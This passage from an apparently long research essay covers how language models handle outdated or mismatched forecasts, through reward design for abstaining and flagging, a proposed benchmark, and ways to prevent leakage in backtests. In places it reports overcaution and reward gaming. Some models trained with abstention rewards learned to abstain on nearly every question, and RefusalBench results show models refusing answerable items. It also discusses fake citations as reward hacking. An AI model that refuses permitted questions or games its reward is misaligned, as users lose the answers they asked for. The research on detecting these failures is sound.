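A model trained for accurate forecasts should learn to correct many mismatches, since answering 4% in December scores better than repeating January's 40%. But if only the probability is scored, the training doesn't reward telling the user about a mismatch, because "40%" and "40% as of 1 January, for calling an election" get the same score. If the training also favours short answers, the model may learn to leave the explanation out. This omission matters most when the model has no better number and the date is the only useful thing it can add.

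Training that scores answers only as right or wrong can also discourage models from admitting ignorance. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *TruthRL*. Their training method has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score −1, a group containing only these answers gives the model no reason to prefer admitting ignorance. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, it is above the group's average and is reinforced.

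They tested both rewards by training Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions from the CRAG dataset using retrieved documents. Before this training, the model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. Rewarding only correct answers raised the share of correct answers to 60.3%, but 39.5% were still wrong and the model almost never abstained. With the three-level reward, 56.6% were correct and 19.4% were wrong, about half the error rate of the model rewarded only for correct answers.

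The citation reward in *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, checks that each citation points to a real search result and that the cited text is relevant to the claim and supports it. Like the ALCE benchmark, it doesn't check whether the cited text answers the user's question.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that training on human preferences can reward answers that merely look well supported, because most evaluators don't check whether the cited source exists. Finding a mismatched forecast takes even more work, since an evaluator has to open the page and compare the forecast's question with the user's. Such training could therefore favour a confident "40%" with a link over a more careful answer.

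Training can change models' citation habits, at least modestly. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared how people and models chose which of 5,192 Wikipedia sentences needed a citation. Models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, and training on people's choices improved agreement by 5.76% on average. A similar method could teach models which forecasts need a date or an explanation, if the people making the choices could see the full question behind each forecast.

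### What happens when models earn rewards for caution

Rewarding a model for abstaining can teach it to abstain almost every time. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent that earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. When they started from a model with no practice at searching, an abstention reward of 0.05 led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions. Searching is hard and often fails, while abstaining earns a small reward every time.

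*KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with the same three-level reward that worked for Wei and colleagues. Early in training, a model often produces groups of answers that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions earn the highest reward. If this happens often enough, the model stops answering before it learns to answer correctly. The same reward can therefore succeed or fail, probably depending on how capable the model is at the start and how hard the questions are.

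Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by setting a separate reward for abstaining on each question. They measured how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly, *p*, then set the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − *p*^0.2. If the model is right half the time, abstaining earns 0.13 and answering earns 0.5 on average, so it should answer. If it is right 5% of the time, it should abstain, because abstaining earns 0.45 and answering earns only 0.05 on average. The method also lowers the reward whenever the model abstains more often than expected.

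In a model that had first been trained on 5,000 example searches, this raised the share of its answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 did worse on both measures, at 64.9% and 48.8%. Flags could be rewarded the same way, with *h* and *c* depending on how far each forecast the model finds is likely to be from the right number.

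Other results also show that the size of the reward matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for abstaining can cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full marks both for correct answers and for admitting uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before, abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another. Under this reward alone, a model could get a perfect score by never answering, although the training also kept the model's behaviour close to what it had been before. Similarly, if any flag earned full marks, a model could get a perfect score by flagging every answer, so only justified flags should earn a reward.

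All these experiments used questions with known answers, and most used small models. They show that rewards can change how often a model answers "I don't know." Flagging a mismatch is harder, because the model has to identify which part of the question differs and still give a useful answer. Nobody appears to have published results from training a model to do this with forecasts.

### Will people ignore the flags?

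One objection is that warnings will become so common that people stop reading them. Many chatbot answers already carry general disclaimers, and readers could easily miss one more.

The objection holds for indiscriminate flags. Suppose 10 of every 100 forecasts are mismatched, with *h* = 1 and *c* = 4 as before. A model that never flags anything does a total harm of 40, from ten missed mismatches at 4 each. A model that flags everything does a total harm of 90, from 90 needless flags at 1 each. A model that catches eight of the ten mismatches and wrongly flags nine of the other 90 forecasts does a total harm of 17.

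If people ignore some of the flags, the threshold should be higher. Let *i* be the share of justified flags that users ignore. A flag then prevents only (1 − *i*) of the harm, and it pays when

*q* > *h* / (*h* + (1 − *i*)*c*)

The threshold for flagging rises from 20% to 33% if users ignore half of the flags, and to 71% if they ignore 90%. Needless flags probably make people ignore justified ones too, so they do more harm than just annoying readers.

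Correcting the number is often the best way to keep flags short. The first sentence of the good early-election answer tells readers that a vote this year is very unlikely, whereas an answer that opens with "There is a 40% chance" and then adds three sentences of warnings misleads anyone who reads only the opening. When a forecast differs from the question in several ways, the model can mention only the difference that changes the probability most. When it has no better number, it can put the date and the event in the same sentence as the forecast.

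## How would one test whether a model notices the mismatch?

Developers who train a model to flag mismatched forecasts will need a way to check whether the training worked. Existing forecasting tests score a model's probabilities, but not whether the model noticed that a page was about something else. Researchers have mostly found such mistakes by reading transcripts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes models that applied one coin's production timeline to a question about another coin. In *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a model mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for pages about an upcoming match. These examples don't establish how often the problem occurs.

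The test described here would measure how often. It is a proposal assembled from existing methods, and nobody appears to have run it. The tester would:

1. Save a page containing a forecast, and write a question that the forecast answers exactly.
2. Write further questions that each differ from the forecast in one part, such as the deadline.
3. Add controls, in which the forecast still fits the question.
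4. Freeze every page the model can see, so that all models read the same evidence and none can read the outcome.
5. Put each question to the model in a new conversation and let it answer in its own words, with no hint that anything might be wrong.
6. Score what the answer says about the forecast separately from the probability it gives.

### Changing one part at a time

Suppose a market page gives a 30% chance, as of 1 June, that Country Y's unemployment rate, as reported by the national statistics office, will reach 6% by 31 December. If a user asks this exact question on 2 June, the model should quote the 30% with its date. The other test questions each change one part of this question, as Wang and colleagues did with facts in MisleadQA.

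| Part changed | The user's question | What the tester can compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| As-of date | The same question, asked on 1 November | The market's price on 1 November |
| Deadline | Will it reach 6% by 30 September? | The price for that deadline, which should be at most 30% |
| Threshold | Will it reach 7% by 31 December? | The price for that threshold, which should be at most 30% |
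| Condition | Will it reach 6% if the central bank raises interest rates? | A conditional forecast, if one exists |
| Deciding source | Will it reach 6% according to the employment agency's count of jobseekers? | A market that uses that count, if one exists |

The tester can keep the page genuine by asking the question later instead of printing an earlier date above the 30%, which would create a forecast that nobody had made. Ahmed and colleagues used the same method for outdated official guidance.

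The changed questions might sound odder than the original, and a model could learn to flag odd questions without comparing them to the page. The tester can prevent this by swapping the pages. Suppose a second page gives a 12% chance of reaching 6% by 30 September. Pairing each of the two questions with each of the two pages gives two matches and two mismatches. Each question and each page then appears in one match and one mismatch, so the model can't get the answer from either one alone. Real markets could supply such pairs, as they could for training.

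Two extra conditions would help explain a model's failures. In one, the model answers without any page, which shows what it would have said anyway. In the other, the tester asks the model in a separate conversation whether the page's forecast fits the question, as in MisleadQA. This helps distinguish models that miss the mismatch from those that detect it but repeat the forecast anyway.

The controls also check that a model still uses good forecasts. In a test by Alur and colleagues, a language model without web search had a Brier score of 0.116 on ForecastBench's market questions. Giving it the matching market price improved this to 0.103, though the price alone scored 0.096. A model that learned to distrust every forecast would lose that benefit.

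### How large should the changes be?

A test should include both differences that matter and ones that don't. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a systematic way to produce both. It starts with questions that leading models could answer correctly from the supplied text, then uses language models to alter the question or the text with 176 kinds of change. The changes fall into six categories: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false assumption in the question, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction that facts can't settle.

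Each category has three levels. At the low level, the change introduces a slight doubt that a competent model should resolve, so it should still answer. This level identifies models that refuse too readily. At the medium and high levels, the model should refuse and give the right reason.

For the unemployment forecast, a low-level change might be to write "by the end of the year" instead of "by 31 December". A medium-level change might move the deadline by three months, and a high-level change might use a page for a market that has already settled. Testers would do better to grade the changes by how far they move the probability than by how different the wording looks. Moving a deadline by one day hardly matters for most questions, but it matters a great deal if the statistics office publishes its figures that day.

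RefusalBench has one set of questions with a single passage each and another with several documents each. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal score on the single passages, correctly refusing and naming the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. The drop still suggests that a forecast test should include several pages per question, because a chatbot's search normally returns more than one.

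On the single passages, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time when it should have, but it also refused over 60% of the low-level items, which it should have answered. Across models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78. A forecast test without answerable questions as controls would have missed these wrong refusals and ranked GPT-4o near the top.

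When models refused, they often gave "missing information" as the reason, even if the real problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. Chatbots could easily overuse "this may be out of date" in the same way. A flag should therefore count as justified only if it names the specific mismatch.

RefusalBench cannot be reused for forecasts without changes, because it treats a request for a prediction as a reason to refuse. Here the user wants a prediction, and the model should usually give one. Muhamed and colleagues also told the models to either answer or give a refusal code, which is a hint that something may be wrong and one that ordinary users don't provide.

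### Replaying old markets

Scoring the probabilities requires outcomes, which can take months to arrive. Researchers often save time by backtesting, which means asking a model about a past event as if it were still in the future. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backtest built from 216 Polymarket markets and an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments written between January 2024 and January 2026.

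The cutoff date for each market in Hindcast is the day before the market closed or the last day of the archive, whichever came first. The database returns only posts written before the cutoff, however the model searches. Ye and colleagues scored each forecast against the outcome and compared it with the market's price at the cutoff.

Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open-weight models tested. For Qwen3-32B, the score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive helped most on subjects such as sports, where people had posted solid information in advance. On entertainment questions, across eight models, it turned 31 more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Most of these questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart. Nearly all resolved as No, but the models treated fans' genuine excitement as evidence for Yes, even though it was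 a poor indicator of chart position.

To test whether a model notices a mismatch, someone could add saved market pages to such an archive, some with old prices and some for neighbouring questions. Forecasting benchmarks normally withhold market prices. Tao and colleagues hide results that show the question's own market price, and Wang, Wang and Deng block known prediction-market sites, so that models can't copy the answer from traders. A test of relaying has to let models see these prices because it measures copying.

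The choice of markets can also bias the test. Ye and colleagues kept only markets where the archive strongly supported the side that eventually won. Wang, Wang and Deng object that this favours questions the archive already answers. In a mismatch test, this selection would make old forecasts look easier to correct than they are. Choosing markets by something known at the cutoff, such as trading volume, would avoid the bias.

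Another problem is that most markets resolve to No, including 83% of those in the pool from which Ye and colleagues chose. A model that lowered every number it found would therefore seem good at correcting forecasts without understanding any of them. Ye and colleagues balanced the outcomes, but a mismatch test should also include many cases where the right probability is higher than the one on the page, such as questions with a later deadline or a lower threshold.

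### Keeping later information out

Letting models use an ordinary search engine, with results limited to pages from before the cutoff, would be much easier but would often reveal the answers. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested such date filters on about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus. At least one page directly revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Including pages with other major clues raised the figures to 71% and 81%.

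Later information got through in four ways:

- **Updated pages.** A search about North Korean missile launches, limited to before November 2021, returned a database first published in 2017. Its owners had kept adding launches until 2023.
- **Sidebars.** A 2016 article had a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that claimed to date from 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
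- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of the conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that there hadn't been one.

El Lahib and colleagues then had a model make forecasts using different groups of pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. This comparison used only questions for which the search had found at least one page with the answer, so the average effect on all questions would be smaller.

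If the page used in a mismatch test leaks the outcome, a model could look skilled when it isn't. Suppose the page gives a forecast of 40%, the event didn't happen, and the model answers 1%. The tester would record an excellent correction of an old forecast, but the model may have read the outcome in a sidebar.

ForecastGym shows how large the effect can be with search tools built for AI. Tao and colleagues saved results from four search services every two days while 150 market questions were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions, using date filters on the three services that offered them. The new results nearly revealed the outcome for 43% of the questions on Serper, 60% on Tavily and 92% on Exa. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with Exa's filtered results, compared with 0.224 with the results saved from Tavily while the questions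 were open.

Only 36.8% of the documents Tao and colleagues saved had a date. Of those, 6.7% had a date later than the day they were saved, often because a match preview had the date of the match.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar check on 150 resolved Polymarket questions. A model that used true snapshots of the web did as well as the market price. With only a filter on publication dates, it beat the market by 0.052. A model that easily beats a busy market in a backtest has therefore probably seen information from after the forecast date.

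Dating a page by when someone saved it is better than using the date printed on it. Wang, Wang and Deng built an archive of about 20 million news pages this way. For pages from live search, they used a language model to judge whether the text was public before the cutoff, and withheld pages if the timing was unclear. This removed 16.0% of roughly 300,000 pages.

The reviewing model saw neither the question nor its answer. This matters especially for forecasts, because a reviewer that knows the outcome may mistake a good forecast for a leak. Wang, Wang and Deng report that another system, which did see the answers, withheld a genuine forecast of an award nomination, even though the forecast was published two days before the announcement.

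Even an old page can leak information about later events through its position in the search results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked highly, though the institute became widely known only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A tester can avoid this problem by saving the complete list of results in its original order.

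Freezing the search results also makes comparisons between models fairer. In ForecastGym, changing the search service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed by only 0.027 when they read the same results. If each chatbot used its own search tool, the test might mostly measure differences between the tools. But a frozen test can't show how often a chatbot's own search finds mismatched forecasts, so that has to be counted separately.

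### What the question and the model can give away

The choice of questions can reveal an outcome even if the model sees no web pages. Suppose a backtest in 2025 includes a question written in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could score the question only if the answer was No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had resolved early in this way.

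Changing deadlines can easily create this problem. If the tester moves a deadline from 2026 to 2030, the question can be scored today only if the event has already happened, because a No isn't certain until the deadline passes. The tester should use only deadlines that have passed, or leave questions with later deadlines out of the Brier score and check only whether the model flags the mismatch.

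Models may also remember outcomes from training, and their stated cutoff dates are only a rough guide to what they know. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it correctly gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, though it could have guessed this from earlier reports. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions and found that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date isn't a reliable fix.

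The safest approach is to save pages for questions that are still open and test only models that are already public, as Tao and colleagues did. Their markets all closed within 14 days, so the wait was short. A test with such short deadlines would provide little evidence about forecasts that are many months old. To test those, the tester would have to wait longer or accept some risk from backtesting.

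### Tracing a wrong number to its source

When a model gives a wrong probability, the tester will want to know where the number came from. It might be the price for another deadline, last month's price for the right deadline, or the model's own estimate. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) studies this problem for rules and benefits by comparing a wrong answer with every documented rule that could have produced it and noting how each matching rule differs from the question.

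For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Oklahoma's July 2025 income limit for parents on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, as 41% of the federal poverty level. That was wrong, but it was Iowa's limit at the time, as well as Oklahoma's limit in 2018 and its limit in 2022 under a different way of counting income. Someone could therefore attribute the error to Iowa's limit or to Oklahoma's old rules, depending on whether they looked only for answers from the wrong state or only for outdated ones.

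Feng proves that when two sources give the same value, the answer alone can't show which one the model used. The answer is the same either way, so a method that considers only the question, the answer and the list of documented rules must give the same result in both cases. If that result names a single source, it is wrong in one of them. More documentation can't remove the ambiguity and may reveal further matches.

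Error counts can depend heavily on which figures the wrong answers are compared with. When Feng compared 981 wrong answers about Medicaid from nine models with only other states' current rules, 58.6% matched another state and nothing else. After Feng added each state's own past rules and other figures to the comparison, that share fell to 33.1%. Part of the fall was inevitable, because a longer list produces more accidental matches. When the answers were shuffled among the states, the share fell by 15.1 percentage points, compared with 25.5 for the actual answers.

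Feng also reanalysed eleven models' answers about French tax law. In one condition, the models could search only the current version of the law, although some questions were about earlier dates. When Feng's list included the amounts in every other version, 79.5% of the wrong answers matched only one of those. Adding other amounts from the applicable version lowered this to 65.6%. Of all the wrong answers, 59.9% were amounts from today's law that didn't appear in the applicable version. The page was too new for the question, whereas a stale forecast is too old, but in both cases the model uses a number from the wrong date.

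Accidental matches will be common with forecasts, because there are only about a hundred whole percentages and a popular event may have dozens of contracts whose prices change every day. Feng's way of allowing for chance is to check how often slightly different numbers would also match. If *W* is the number of wrong answers, *O* the number that match only the suspected kind of source, and *N* the number of matches expected from nearby values, then the score is

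(*O* − *N*) / (*W* − *N*)

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong probabilities, 60 of which equal the price for another deadline. If numbers a point or two away would have matched 20 times, the score is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. A score of 0 would mean the matches are no more common than expected by chance.

A tester who controls the pages can do better by planting a number, showing the model the page with 30% in one conversation and an otherwise identical page with 37% in another. If the answer changes from 30% to 37%, the number came from the page. Feng did something similar by adding a rule from a known source to each Medicaid question, and seven models repeated the planted value 90.2% of the time. Some of the planted values were a state's own limits from 2018. When the list contained only other states' rules, Feng's method wrongly labelled half of the answers that repeated these limits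 as coming from another state. The tester should leave answers based on planted numbers out of the accuracy scores, because nobody made the 37% forecast.

### Measuring flags and corrections

Five measures would cover the main ways in which an answer can be good or bad.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Relayed mismatches | The share of mismatched forecasts that the model gives as its answer without naming the difference |
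| Justified flags | The share of the model's flags that name a real difference |
| Needless flags | The share of matched forecasts that the model flags |
| Correct adjustment | How far the model's number moves from the found forecast towards the right one |
| Brier score on the question asked | The squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome of the user's question, not the page's |

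The adjustment can be calculated as

(answer − found forecast) / (right number − found forecast)

A score of 0 means the model repeated the found forecast, 1 means it made the full correction, and above 1 means it overcorrected. If the page gives 40%, the right number is 4% and the model answers 13%, the score is (13 − 40) / (4 − 40) = 0.75. The right number would usually be the current market price for the user's exact question, which is itself only an estimate. The formula is unstable when the two forecasts are close together, so it should apply only when they differ by at least about 10 percentage points. If the model gives a limit such as "at most 30%", the tester can record separately whether the limit is valid.

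The test needs to score whether the model points out the mismatch separately from the number it gives, because a model might answer 4% without mentioning the old forecast, or explain that the forecast is old and still repeat its 40%.

An average Brier score can also hide important differences between models on questions near their deadline, because many of those forecasts have very low probabilities. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips gets a better (lower) overall score of about 0.10. The tester should compare models on the same questions and report the results for each type of mismatch separately. Paleka and colleagues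 also recommend reporting calibration and a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

### Who decides whether an answer contains a flag?

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so a language model would probably do most of the scoring. The tester can tell the scoring model which difference to look for, as in training. People still need to check a sample of its scores.

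RefusalBench shows why one automatic judge isn't enough. Four language models wrote the altered questions and checked their quality. On the single-passage set, they approved 91.0% of their own questions on average, but only 82.1% of those written by other models. Claude 4 Sonnet approved only 75.7% of its own questions, while the other models approved 97.3% of them. Some pairs of judges agreed barely more often than chance. Muhamed and colleagues therefore kept only questions that all four approved, and a human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample.

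Automatic judges can do well on narrow tasks. Ahmed and colleagues had one classify answers as up to date, outdated or unclear, and it matched the final human labels on 92.5% of the 200 answers they checked. The two human labellers had agreed on only 76% of those answers, so a third person settled the other 48. A forecast test would also need clear rules for borderline answers, such as "a January forecast put it at 40%", which gives the date but doesn't explain why it matters.

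Even a small rate of judging errors can distort the results for a careful model. Suppose a model needlessly flags 5% of matched forecasts, and the judge wrongly records a flag in 5% of the answers that have none. The model will appear to flag nearly 10%, almost double its true rate. The sample that people check should therefore include many controls, not just answers in which the judge recorded a flag.

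### A worked example

Imagine a test with 100 mismatched forecasts and 100 matched ones. A model flags 70 of the mismatched forecasts, naming the right difference each time, relays 24, and silently corrects six. It also flags 10 of the matched forecasts. Its rate of relayed mismatches is therefore 24%, and its rate of needless flags is 10%.

In the test, 70 of the model's 80 flags (87.5%) are justified. But half of the forecasts in the test are mismatched, and the share in real use is probably different. If it is 30%, then of every 1,000 forecasts the model finds, 300 are mismatched and 700 match.

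| Per 1,000 forecasts found | The model in the example | A model that flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched forecasts flagged | 210 | 300 |
| Mismatched forecasts not flagged | 90 | 0 |
| Needless flags | 70 | 700 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 75% | 30% |

The model that flags everything never misses a mismatch, so it would do best on a test of only mismatched forecasts. In use, 70% of its flags would be needless, even if it named the right difference whenever there was one. If a missed mismatch does four times as much harm as a needless flag, as in the earlier training example, the first model does as much harm as at most 430 needless flags, and the one that flags everything does as much as 700.

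The 75% depends heavily on how common mismatches are, which nobody has measured. If only 10% of 1,000 forecasts were mismatched, the same model would flag 70 of the 100 mismatched forecasts and 90 of the 900 matched ones, so 44% of its flags would be justified. Developers should therefore report the two rates from the test, 70% and 10%, and calculate the share of justified flags for several plausible proportions of mismatched forecasts.

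A hundred controls are also too few for a precise answer. If a model flags 10 of them, its true rate of needless flags could plausibly be from about 5.5% to 17.4%. With 30% of forecasts mismatched, the share of its flags that are justified could be from 63% to 85%. With 400 controls and the same 10% rate, that range would narrow to roughly 69% to 80%. These ranges assume that the controls are independent. If the tester writes ten questions about the same unemployment forecast, a model that misreads the page may get all ten wrong. Many different forecasts are therefore better than many versions of a few.
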